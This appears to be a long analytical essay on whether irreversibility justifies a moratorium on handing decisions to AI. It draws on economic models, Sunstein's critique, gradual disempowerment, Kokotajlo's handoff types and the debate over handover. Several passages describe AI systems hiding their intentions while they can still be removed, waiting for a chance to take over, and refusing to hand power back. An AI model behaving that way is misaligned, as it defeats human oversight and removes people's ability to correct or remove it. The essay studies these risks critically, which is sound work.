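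The argument also changes if people can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning, and their example is offshore oil, where companies drill to find out how much there is. They agree with critics that this strengthens the case for some development. But they think dependent learning is unusual in environmental questions, since biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without cutting down the forest.

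Where learning requires acting, they added, the best choice depends on how much action is needed. If irreversibly handing over 1% of decisions were enough to reveal the truth about a successor, that trial would be worth 7.96, almost as much as waiting would be if the knowledge came without acting. If only a full handover would reveal it, waiting would be worth 2 and acting now would be worth 4.

### Models of AI adoption

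Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied this way of thinking to AI. In their model, each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to cause a disaster, after which every sector still using it suffers damage in proportion to its capabilities. Some sectors will be unable to switch back. A planner should move a sector to the new technology when

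$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left(\frac{Q_O}{\rho - g_O} - \frac{(\alpha - \delta)Q_N}{\rho - g_N}\right)$$

The left side is the immediate gain, where $Q_N$ and $Q_O$ are the qualities of the new and old technologies and $\alpha$ is how well the new one suits the sector. On the right side, $\mu$ is the probability that the new technology is dangerous, $\lambda$ is the rate at which a disaster would occur if it is, and $\eta$ is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. The bracketed expression is the lasting loss to a sector that cannot switch back, where $\delta$ is the damage, $\rho$ is the discount rate, and $g_O$ and $g_N$ are the growth rates for the old and new technologies.

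Every year without a disaster lowers $\mu$, the chance that the new technology is dangerous, so the best plan is to adopt it slowly at first and speed up later. In one illustration, that chance starts at 20%, a dangerous technology would take 20 years on average to cause a disaster, half the sectors could not switch back after adopting, and the old technology grows by 2% a year. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, the best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. If no disaster has happened by then, the chance of danger will have fallen to about 3%.

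If the new technology grows by 3.8% instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. More capable technology would do more damage in a disaster, and when growth is close to the discount rate, the loss from a short delay is small compared with everything that comes later. Unregulated firms would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage.

These results depend on the assumption that people learn about danger as time passes, however little AI they use. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this lab learning and compares it with learning by doing, in which the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of AI that society has adopted. He calls a planner optimistic if they would adopt AI even with no prospect of learning. The table shows how learning changes early adoption, compared with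 having no way to learn.

| How the planner learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By adopting AI | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist unless the outlook is too bleak |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

If we add Gans's learning by doing to the handover example, handing over an irreversible share $x$ in the first period is worth $2 + 8x - 6x^2$. The best share is two thirds, which is worth about 4.67. That is slower than the full handover people would choose if they expected to learn nothing, but far from a moratorium. If people could undo the handover without loss, a full handover would be worth trying as long as the chance of a bad successor was below 40%, compared with 25% without learning.

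More recent models combine the two ways of learning or add new ones. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) let people learn both from using a technology and from the passage of time, and assume that nobody can scale the technology back down. The firm developing it may gain more than society from success, suffer less from failure, and know more than the regulator. They prove that an adaptive speed limit, a cap that rises as new information arrives, gives the regulator the best worst-case result. She sets the cap at the level she would choose herself given what she knows. If a firm that is more willing than society to take risks still goes slower than the cap allows, its caution benefits society too.

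They argue for pacing AI development rather than stopping it. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because the more powerful systems of the following years did no significant harm and people learned a great deal from them.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. In the model, extra time helps only if safety research uses it to reduce the risk. Gan takes the numbers from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Development at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, and a regulator can allow a year of delay before a rival catches up. To stay under a cap on monthly risk, research has to cut the danger from the final AI model by a factor of about 57. That would take about 17 months even if a company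 devoted all its computing power to safety.

Gan finds that a regulator can meet both the cap and the deadline only if safety research is at least 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes. One policy that meets both is to do only safety research at first, then follow the full-speed development path. At the lowest productivity at which this policy works, the risk falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so nobody knows whether a year's delay would be enough.

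Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also asks how long to wait for safety to improve, but counts only people alive today, some of whom would die of ordinary causes during a delay. In most of his cases, the best delay is a few years at most. Very fast or very slow progress in safety favours an early launch, because people either soon learn enough or would gain almost nothing by waiting. Delays are longest when the initial risk is high and progress is fairly slow but still worth waiting for.

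### What waiting could teach about a successor

All these models take the rate of learning as given, which is the number people know least about for AI succession. In the handover example, $q$ can also stand for the share of bad successors that research would catch in time, assuming no false alarms. Waiting is again worth $2 + 6q$, so it is better only if research would catch more than a third of the bad successors.

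Researchers could learn some of what matters without handing anything over to AI. They could test whether an AI system has the aims it appears to have, study how it works internally, and watch how weaker systems behave over many years in jobs where people can overrule them. Neuroscientists and philosophers might make progress on whether such systems are conscious, which is one of Scott Alexander's worries about AI successors, though it is unclear what evidence would settle the question.

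We might learn other facts only after a handover. Gans points out that laboratory studies can find the direct effects of AI but not the effects that appear once everyone has adapted to it. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and still change how people behave when millions use it. Similarly, we would learn little from tests on one AI system about how a society of them would treat humans, or each other, after several generations.

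*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of firms adopting AI, treats a pilot as a middle option between deploying and waiting, in which a firm pays a limited cost to learn and can still back out. But a trial of an AI successor may reveal much less than a trial of office software, because a capable system that knows people can still remove it has good reason to behave well, whatever it would do otherwise. People most need to see how it acts when they can no longer stop it, and by then it is too late to use what they learn.

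A quiet period is also easy to misread. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each year without a disaster is evidence that a technology is safe, because a dangerous one would cause disasters at a steady rate. But a bad successor that was waiting for its chance would cause none in the meantime, so forty calm years would be much weaker evidence than the model implies.

Another problem is that developers will replace the systems that researchers study. Gan assumes that most safety knowledge carries over to stronger models, and finds that the gap between what regulators need and what they can guarantee widens when that knowledge loses value in the transfer.

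Finally, some of the uncertainty is about what would make a successor good. The payoffs of 10, −30 and 0 represent judgements about the worth of different futures, and two people could agree on every fact about an AI system but disagree about those numbers. Supporters of a long reflection hope that deliberation would improve such judgements. If it would, and if the people who decide later are at least as wise as those who chose to wait, better judgements may be the greatest benefit of waiting.

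If neither research nor reflection would change anyone's mind, option value does not support a temporary moratorium. In the example, people who put the chance of a good successor above 75% should hand over at once, and those who put it lower should refuse permanently.

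## The objection that every choice is irreversible

Giving something up to avoid irreversible steps makes sense only if people can tell those steps apart from others. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives examples that make this look difficult. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he never gets the afternoon back. A couple who spend July in Greece cannot spend that July anywhere else. People who divorce will still have been married. A government that builds a highway in May can replace it later, but it cannot use the land for anything else that May.

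These examples suggest an argument against singling out irreversible steps at all:

1. Time runs one way, so every act permanently rules out whatever else people could have done at that moment.
2. Whether an act counts as irreversible depends on how people describe it. Nobody can undo "building a highway in May", but a government can undo "having a highway here".
3. No description is better than any other.
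4. Irreversible acts are therefore not a special class, and nobody has a reason to pay extra to avoid them.

Sunstein accepts that time runs one way and that the description matters, but he does not draw the sceptical conclusion. He thinks that when environmentalists worry about irreversibility, they specifically mean a large and lasting change for the worse.

Describing a step differently can also make almost anything look reversible. Loggers who clear an ancient forest can restore "a forest" by planting trees, even though they can't restore "this forest". If an AI system sets a country's budget for 2031, nobody can undo its having done so, but people can stop it from setting the next one. And if all that matters is that "somebody governs the country", even a complete handover to AI leaves nothing to reverse.

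The objection's weak premise is that no description is better than any other. People deciding what to do want to know what they will still be able to do afterwards, and some descriptions are much more useful for working that out than others. The earlier definition of an irreversible step allows for this by referring to "the respects that matter", but somebody still has to specify which respects those are.

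### What people lose when they lose options

Every act closes off some options, but some acts close off far more than others. Simply counting the options would not measure this, because an afternoon of tennis rules out millions of other afternoons that differ only trivially. A better measure is how well people can expect to do with the options they have left:

$$V(S) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{s \in S} u(s \mid \text{news})\Big]$$

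Here $S$ is the set of options still open, and $u(s \mid \text{news})$ is how good option $s$ looks to people given what they have learned by the time they choose. An act that shrinks $S$ to a smaller set $S'$ makes them worse off by $V(S) - V(S')$.

Listing the same option under two names does not change the maximum, so nobody can inflate the loss by describing it in more detail. Losing an option nobody would ever have chosen adds nothing to the loss. By this measure, Jones loses one afternoon's work and keeps nearly all his other options, while people who hand over every decision keep only the options their successor leaves them. Somebody still has to judge how good each option is, but an open disagreement about values is easier to argue about than a choice of words.

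This reply raises the question of whether irreversibility is just another name for seriousness. Sunstein observes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, yet nobody takes special precautions against it. On one reading, he says, irreversibility is only "a kind of amplifier" that makes a harm bigger by making it last. On that reading, a special rule for irreversible harms would be a rule for big harms.

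But a choice can be irreversible in the economic sense without being serious. Suppose a firm can buy a van for £20,000 and resell it for £15,000, and will learn next week whether it has won the contract it needs the van for. If the odds are even, buying now carries an expected loss of £2,500 that the firm could avoid by waiting. The loss would not be a disaster, but the firm has the same kind of reason to wait as a government deciding about a forest.

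Two steps can also be equally serious and equally irreversible, yet give different reasons to wait. Suppose a new reactor design and a scheme to cool the climate carry the same chance of the same permanent disaster. Tests due within a year will show whether the reactor is safe, but nobody can learn anything about the cooling scheme without trying it, so a year's delay would only inform the decision about the reactor. How much people should give up to keep an option open therefore depends on what they can learn by waiting, as well as on how serious the step is.

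### Irreversible losses on both sides

Even if a premium is justified in principle, both choices may deserve one. A country that cuts its use of fossil fuels may build nuclear plants instead, and Sunstein notes that these carry irreversible risks of their own. Closing a logging road may protect a forest, or it may stop crews from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein concluded that a strong rule against taking risks forbids every option, including doing nothing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the usual reply is that most such rules apply only to severe dangers, and that the harms of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. If so, applying the rule still requires someone to compare those harms.

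Economists have made this comparison for climate change. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, described two conflicting kinds of caution. A society that expects to learn more might emit less now to avoid lasting damage, or invest less in pollution control to avoid buying equipment that turns out to be useless.

Pindyck (1998) showed in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* that the cost of the equipment can matter more. In his numerical example, ending emissions of a pollutant costs an unrecoverable $2 billion. If future damage were certain, society should adopt the policy once each ton of the pollutant did $16 of damage a year. With the uncertainty he assumed, the threshold doubles to $32. The damage is currently $20, so society should wait, even though the policy passes the ordinary test.

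In this model, irreversibility is a reason to delay protecting the environment, because adopting the policy commits society to all future emission cuts, while waiting a month commits it to only one more month of emissions. Pindyck grants that treating the entire cost as unrecoverable may be extreme. Other models produce different results. Saphores and Carr, for example, found that society should cut emissions immediately if the uncertainty is large enough.

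The same reasoning favours waiting in the case of AI succession, because the handover commits people to everything at once. Each year of a moratorium commits them only to that year's losses, provided that they can lift it when they want to. A moratorium might be hard to lift if it creates a permanent agency and firms that profit from it, and it would then be a large commitment too.

A year's losses could also be enormous. Bostrom, in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might prevent many of these deaths. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Suppose a successful launch would raise people's average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 1,400. If $x$ is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

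$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any $x$ below about 97%. In a discussion of the paper, Bostrom agreed that people also care about things this calculation leaves out, such as the world not ending. But the deaths are a real objection to treating a moratorium as the reversible choice. It keeps the decision open for humanity as a whole, but not for those who die before anyone makes it.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, had reached a very different conclusion when he also counted possible future people. Because galaxies last for billions of years, he calculated that lowering the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth delaying the colonisation of nearby galaxies by more than 10 million years. This holds even though he estimated that each second of delay loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives, because stars burn on with nobody using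 their energy.

He added that people who count only those already alive, or sure to exist, would have to balance safety against speed. The two papers reach different conclusions mainly because they differ on who counts. Both treat the losses from delay and from disaster as irreversible, so irreversibility alone cannot settle which is worse. The 2003 argument also does not count against every kind of successor, because Bostrom defined the failure to avoid as the loss of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or of most of its potential, and a flourishing AI civilisation might not be a failure under that definition.

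### Counting the harm twice

The estimated cost of a permanent loss is already large because it includes the loss in every future year. Suppose people's enjoyment of a valley is worth £1 million a year, and planners discount the future at 4% a year. Losing the valley forever then costs £25 million. A planner who adds a surcharge to that figure because the loss is permanent has counted its permanence twice.

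A premium should cover only the chance to learn something before deciding, because the £25 million already includes everything else. Even that chance is easy to count twice. Suppose the valley is equally likely to be worth £10 million or £40 million, and planners will find out which in a year. A developer's project would bring in £30 million if it started now but only £18 million if it started a year late. Building now is worth 30 − 25 = £5 million on average. If the planners wait, there is a 50% chance that the valley turns out to be worth £10 million, in which case they build and gain £8 million. Otherwise they leave it alone and gain nothing. Waiting is therefore worth £4 million on average, so they should build now.

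This calculation already includes everything the planners could gain by learning. If they also subtracted £2 million because the project is irreversible, building would seem to be worth only £3 million, and they would wrongly wait.

So a premium belongs only in an analysis that ignores later choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related complaint about precautionary principles, that any reasonable version amounts to existing practice done properly. That would be a good reason to drop the premium if anyone could do the full calculation for AI succession, but nobody can list the possible successors, let alone give their probabilities. Real decisions will therefore rest on cruder comparisons. A rough premium may improve them, though it will be hard to check whether it is even roughly the right size.

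### If later deciders are no wiser

Keeping options open has little value if the people who choose later will choose no better than we would now. If people in 1760 had put off the Industrial Revolution for fifty years to study it, they would probably have learned very little about how it would turn out. A critic of a moratorium could reasonably expect the same of a delay in AI.

However, people can choose better without becoming wiser if they are better informed. A patient who waits a week for a biopsy result is no wiser afterward, but he knows whether he needs the operation. But people may have to become wiser to decide what kind of future is worth wanting, and supporters of a long reflection have to explain why that would happen.

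Sunstein reports that the economists Thomas Schelling and Vernon Smith expected later generations to be richer or better able to deal with environmental problems. They used this to argue against expensive climate precautions now, since the relatively poor would be paying to help the relatively rich. For AI succession, the same expectation supports waiting, because it suggests that later generations will be better at making the decision, which a handover now would take away from them.

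Later deciders could also be worse than we are. They might rush because a rival country was ahead, or AI systems might have talked them into a bad choice. The formula for $V(S)$ assumes that people always pick the best option given what they know. If they don't, extra options can do harm. Suppose leaving later deciders the power to hand over control would gain 5 if they used it well and lose 20 if they used it badly. Leaving them that power is worthwhile only if the probability that they would use it well is above 80%.

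Sunstein calls the benefit of giving up such flexibility precommitment value. His example is Ulysses, whose crew tied him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Precommitment value can justify a moratorium, but a different kind from the one that option value supports. People who expect their successors to know more should make the moratorium easy to lift when good news arrives, whereas those who distrust their successors should make it hard to lift and accept that it may outlast the reasons for it.

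### Whether the premium is status quo bias

People may want to avoid irreversible change simply because they are used to things as they are. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. In one study it describes, researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it, and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58.3% preferred to keep the less reliable service, and 5.8% preferred the reliable one.

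Bostrom and Ord propose testing for this bias by asking people who think that raising a certain quantity would be bad whether lowering it would be bad too. Those who say yes have to explain why the present level is better than any nearby level. Few levels are better than all those near them, so people who cannot explain it are probably biased.

Here the quantity could be the share of important decisions that AI systems make. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering that share has to explain why today's level is better than the alternatives. Bostrom and Ord accept some explanations, including the cost of the transition and the risk that a change would turn out badly. But they argue that uncertainty alone does not favour the status quo, because a change might also turn out much better than expected.

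Supporters of a moratorium can answer that raising the share may be impossible to undo, while holding it steady leaves people free to move it either way later. This answer does not depend on today's level being the best one. AI succession would also be a very large change, and Bostrom and Ord note that their test is less conclusive for such changes because a wide range of levels is more likely to contain a local optimum.

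One example used to support this objection is an imagined tribe of Australopithecus debating whether to raise its intelligence to the human level. The tribe could not have foreseen poetry or humour, and a vote for caution would have prevented both. However, the people who now judge that this change went well are the ones it produced. An AI successor might judge its own rise just as favourably, whatever had happened to humans.

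The idea behind the reversal test also suggests a check on the premium. Suppose a treaty would permanently destroy every means of building advanced AI. Anyone who demands a premium before an irreversible handover should also demand one before signing this treaty. If they would sign it at once, they may have good reasons for opposing AI, but irreversibility is not one of them. Loss aversion makes this mistake easy. Sunstein thinks much of the appeal of precaution comes from people's tendency to feel losses from the status quo more keenly than missed benefits, such as a cure that nobody discovers.

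### Losing something unique

People can mean more than the loss of option value when they call a loss irreversible. Someone who mourns the extinction of tigers regrets more than losing the option of seeing one. On Sunstein's second conception, a loss is irreversible when the thing lost is unique and people do not value it in the same way as money or its other possible replacements. He calls such losses incommensurable. An artificial watercourse may carry the same water as the wild river it replaced, but people who valued the river for its origins and history have still lost it.

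AI succession could involve losses of this kind. A successor might produce finer music than humans ever did, but that would not replace human music. Even if humans returned to power after two centuries of AI rule and could make all the decisions they made before, they could not restore an unbroken history of human self-government.

Sunstein says that unique things are not infinitely valuable. Parents take some precautions to protect their children and not others, and people will pay only so much to save a beach. But they can't work out how much to pay from the beach's uniqueness alone. Option value is the difference between two amounts on a single scale, and calling a loss incommensurable means denying that a single scale captures it. People who trade a unique thing for something else implicitly put a value on it, but they have to choose that value.

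Uniqueness does not settle which side to favour, either. A person who dies while waiting for a cure is as irreplaceable as a species.

Some philosophers have tried to derive a rule from such cases without quantifying the loss. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen Gardiner proposes that people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He limits this rule to situations where they cannot estimate the probabilities, care little about gains above what that option guarantees, would find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable, and face realistic threats.

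The case for a moratorium applies well to parts of this proposal, because nobody has reliable probabilities and some possible successors would be terrible. But people dying of old age may care a great deal about what a good successor could bring. Keeping humans in charge does not guarantee an acceptable outcome either, since humans could ruin their own future without AI.

Uniqueness does support a duty to look carefully before committing. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires officials to study a project's environmental effects before going ahead. In a 1989 case that Sunstein discusses, Judge Stephen Breyer explained that a court might halt work until the study is done because officials are unlikely to tear down a nearly finished project, whatever the study finds. The Supreme Court had by then rejected automatic injunctions in environmental cases, so judges still had to weigh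 the harm from stopping work. A similar law for AI could require a ministry to report on what people would lose before it gave an AI system a job, and could bar the ministry from dismissing existing staff until the report was done.

### When to pay a premium

A general form of the condition for waiting in the two-period example brings together the main things a premium depends on. Suppose people would take a step now if they expected to learn nothing more about it. Waiting a year first is worthwhile if

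$$p \times q \times \min(H, c) > B$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the step is bad and, as before, $q$ is the chance that a bad step would be detected in time, assuming no false alarms. $H$ is the further harm a bad step would do if people left it in place, and $c$ is the loss from undoing it. $B$ is the net benefit people expect from the step during the year, including any lives it would save. The left side is the irreversibility premium.

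Suppose a step has a 5% chance of being bad, people would discover a bad step within a year half the time, and leaving a bad step in place would do 400 units of harm. If nobody could undo the step, the premium would be 10 units. If people could undo it at a loss of 40 units, the premium would be 1 unit.

News helps only if the people in charge act on it, so $q$ has to be lower if they might ignore a warning. The value of $H$ can't be measured if it includes the loss of something unique, so a legislature would have to decide how much it was willing to give up to avoid that loss.

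The rule has no separate category of irreversible steps. The premium rises smoothly with $c$ until undoing the step would be as bad as living with it, then stays constant, so the sceptics are right that irreversible acts are not a natural class. A premium can be set without such a class, but a moratorium has to permit or forbid each step, so its drafters need at least rough estimates of these quantities for each one. What it takes to undo a step is probably the easiest of them to study, because people have taken back powers, rebuilt lost skills and tried to recall technologies before, and have left records of the effort involved.

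## Delegating economic and political decisions to AI

Most delegations of decisions to AI look easy to reverse at first, since a firm can cancel its subscription or a minister can sign an order. Reversing them may become harder over the years, a worry that predates today's AI. In his 2000 *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. It describes a society that lets machines make more and more of its decisions because the machines' decisions are better. Eventually the society becomes too complicated for people to run, and they depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide.

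Nobody in that story seizes power or decides to give it away. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop the idea for modern AI in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small increases in the use of AI, without a sudden leap in its abilities or a plot by AI systems, and that the loss could become "effectively irreversible". By October 2026 the mainstream press had covered the idea, in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

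### How people stop being necessary

According to Kulveit and colleagues, people keep large institutions working in their interest explicitly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the institutions need their work. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever had to do without it. For example, shops sell coffee to ordinary people because ordinary people have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their labour. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP.

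Competition could gradually reduce human control over business decisions. If an AI system picks investments faster and better than managers do, a firm that makes people check every choice will fall behind. Suppose firms that keep people in charge start with 90% of a market and grow by 5% a year, while firms that let AI systems decide start with 10% and grow by 15%. After 24 years each group has about half the market, and after 50 years the firms that keep people in charge have less than 9%. This happens without any firm shrinking or changing its policy, so there is no single moment when business hands control to AI.

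Expecting AI to take over jobs can speed up the loss of human skills. A trainee who thinks AI will soon do her job has less reason to learn it, and her employer has less reason to teach her, so fewer people can do the work if the firm later wants to return it to humans. Wages may not fall early enough to warn people. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

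Governments also need people to pay taxes, run the administration and fight. Suppose a state raises 85% of its revenue from people's work and spending. A nationwide refusal to pay would bring it down within months. Thirty years later, its revenue has tripled, but 95% now comes from taxes on AI companies. Public services may be much better, but the same refusal would cost the government only 5% of its revenue.

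Rulers have always had to consider that soldiers and police officers might refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated security forces would not have to. Elections might continue as usual while politicians relied on AI systems to work out what to legislate, how to word it and what the existing law was.

Kulveit and colleagues think that using one institution to repair another could backfire. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people have money again but depend on a government that no longer needs them. Companies can meanwhile spend their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Culture might not correct the problem either. Harmful ideologies have so far needed living communities to carry them, which limited the damage they could do before they died out with their followers. AI systems that write, recommend and consume culture could remove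 that limit.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people are rich and safe but decide little, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Relative disempowerment is harder to reverse before it is too late, because people live well and few of them are trying to regain control.

### How strong the argument is

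The argument that governments become less accountable when they need their citizens less rests mostly on reasoning about incentives, and the historical evidence for it is thin. The best evidence comes from "rentier" states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to answer less to their citizens. But Norway stayed a democracy after it found oil, so institutions can outlast the dependence that helped to create them. It is unclear how long they can do so, because the Norwegian state still needs its citizens for nearly everything else.

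*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, notes that such accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose their influence. This may not hold, because chip factories and data centres need stable countries and paying customers. A society whose households could no longer buy much might stop funding new AI before people were fully disempowered. But an interruption would not necessarily return power to people. If a slump halted automation at 80%, people would still depend on the AI systems already running and would have less money to replace them.

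Another objection is that people who lose their jobs to AI could keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's reply that the English landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

In follow-up work, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) broadened the problem. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control even if no AI system gains it, and they can lose it to systems far below superintelligence. If thousands of pricing programs react to one another in ways no regulator can follow, the regulator has lost control of prices. She would have to rebuild her ability to steer them, because no one else has control that she could demand back.

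### How much people have delegated so far

Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, reported on 30 September that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their users, and he was citing Anthropic's own measurements. The figure does not show how closely people were checking the work or how long they would need to take it over again, and a moratorium would depend on both.

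Figures for governments are much scarcer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes software from defence contractors that automatically assigns tasks to drones and proposes "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The Pentagon's plan for joint command relies on AI to interpret incoming information for commanders, and one of its five lines of effort is to bring nuclear command and communications into the same strategy. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework for measuring progress on the wider version of this plan, which includes allies. These sources describe what people have built or intend to build, but they don't establish what share of decisions commanders have stopped making themselves.

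Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, how much money those systems spend without supervision, and their role in drafting policy. They also suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research wants AI companies to tell the government how much of their research process they have automated. Such reports would cost little, and without them a legislature might not learn that it had lost an option until it tried to use it.

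### Trust-handoff and decision-handoff

Counting decisions would still mix up two kinds of handoff that *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes. Daniel Kokotajlo belongs to the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts supplied the numbers for Gan's model. In a trust-handoff, AI systems could take control if they chose to, and people rely on them not to. In a decision-handoff, AI systems make the important decisions in practice, even if people formally approve them. Kokotajlo compares a decision-handoff to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is law, but someone trying to predict whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier.

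People can hand off trust or decisions to AI on a small scale. A programmer hands off trust if she lets Claude write most of her code and would not notice a hidden security flaw. If she also accepts whatever design it suggests, she hands off decisions too.

On the large scale, Kokotajlo expects the trust-handoff to come earlier than the decision-handoff, perhaps much earlier. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he uses as an example, an AI system is helping to run the security of its own network and designing its successor by September 2027. In one ending it goes on to take over the world, but for several months human executives keep arguing and issuing orders, which it obeys, even though they have already passed the point of no return. Kokotajlo guesses that powerful people will hand off trust too early and decisions too late, keeping a human in the loop who mostly slows things down. If he is right,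 a moratorium based on whether humans still sign off on decisions would track the decision-handoff, which is the less dangerous of the two.

Readers of the post objected that both terms are hard to define. One commenter wrote that a company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and workers as a class could expropriate shareholders, but nobody would call either situation a trust-handoff. Kokotajlo's ideal outcomes include one in which AI systems monitor each other so well that people never hand off trust, yet his list of trust-handoffs includes a very similar arrangement where people are safe unless all the AI systems collude. Another commenter asked about a president who makes every decision himself using briefings written by an AI system. It also seems unlikely that anyone will ever make a choice that feels like handing off trust.

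Kokotajlo accepted much of this and asked for better terms, though he denied that his own were unfalsifiable. The critic preferred to ask how much oversight people have, how good the checks and balances are, and whether one AI system has power or many competing ones do. Those questions are easier to investigate, but the distinction between a decision-handoff and a trust-handoff is still useful for judging reversibility. People who change their minds after a decision-handoff alone face problems of competence and cost. After a trust-handoff, they also need the consent of the systems they want to remove.

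### The case for handing over

Some people think humanity should accept all this and try to do it well. Scott Alexander defends handover in his 2026 essay "Against Against Handover". Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, lists the five versions of handover as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The names suggest very different amounts of power. In political theory, for example, a night-watchman state only keeps the peace and enforces contracts. Alexander seems to favour the last version, God, which depends on the fully aligned AI described earlier. Nearly all the difficulty is in assuming such an AI. With one, this version is hard to object to, because any restriction people added would tend to make the result worse.

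In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues more fully for handing decisions to AI. He thinks developers could make AI systems more virtuous than people, that such systems will be far more intelligent, and that events may soon move too fast for human decisions. He thinks a human veto would help little, like a beginner's veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. The systems he proposes would keep revising their moral views. Every past society made terrible moral mistakes, so ours is probably making some too, and he fears an AI that preserves our mistakes.

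He thinks AI systems should take over most decisions only after people have strong evidence that the systems are not scheming. By then, the systems should also be good at philosophy, willing to change their values, consistent in what they want, and vastly more intelligent than people, and they should have proved themselves on smaller matters, such as running a company. He criticises some attempts to prevent gradual disempowerment. He would happily restrain AI systems that only maximise profit, but he is wary of rules that keep AI out of government, because they make a good handoff less likely.

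He also expects even a slow handoff to involve some definite choices, such as giving AI systems control of the legal system, when people could check whether his conditions are met. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which no such choice is necessary, because human legislators keep passing laws that AI systems write. People can prepare for a vote, but if there isn't one, they may never discuss his conditions.

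Teslo, writing in November 2026, replies mainly to Alexander. She asks how anyone could establish that a godlike AI was benevolent, what democracy would mean under its rule, and when most of humanity would get to consent. She also doubts that people would still be useful to one another. An employee of a large AI lab told her that he did not prefer permanent disempowerment but saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived. Another critic, Zhou (2026), writes in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* of getting the same feeling from Alexander's essay as from much smaller delegations, such as a talk whose slides Claude had obviously written.

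Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the complaint about democracy. He argued that voters already hand power to representatives, and that on many views decisions should be judged by how good they are, not by who makes them. He added that if AI systems turn out to have moral claims, keeping them out of power might disenfranchise far more minds than letting them in. But the comparison with representatives overlooks voters' ability to remove a disappointing government without its cooperation, which is the feature of elections that matters most here.

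There may be an option between handing control to AI and refusing to build superintelligence. Mowshowitz describes a proposal by the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak to keep people in control by having AI systems monitor other AI systems, with trustworthy ones staying ahead of the rest. The proposal would require a cap on the speed of AI progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set one.

### Whether AI systems would hand power back

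Supporters of handover can answer Teslo by promising a handback, in which AI systems return decision-making to humans. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a legal process, similar to a constitutional convention, that would let humans retake control if they had given it up early.

Well-meaning AI systems might also return power without being asked if they concluded that people had handed it over in a panic or without wide enough consent. They might also do so once they had achieved the limited purpose for which they took charge, such as ending an arms race, or if going further required them to become more capable and they could not guarantee that their improved versions would be trustworthy.

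But these are all things a good AI system would do. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the systems in charge are bad, and that a handback clause would work 95% of the time with good systems and 5% of the time with bad ones. The clause would work 86% of the time overall, but it would fail in 19 out of 20 cases where the systems are bad, which are the cases people wrote it for.

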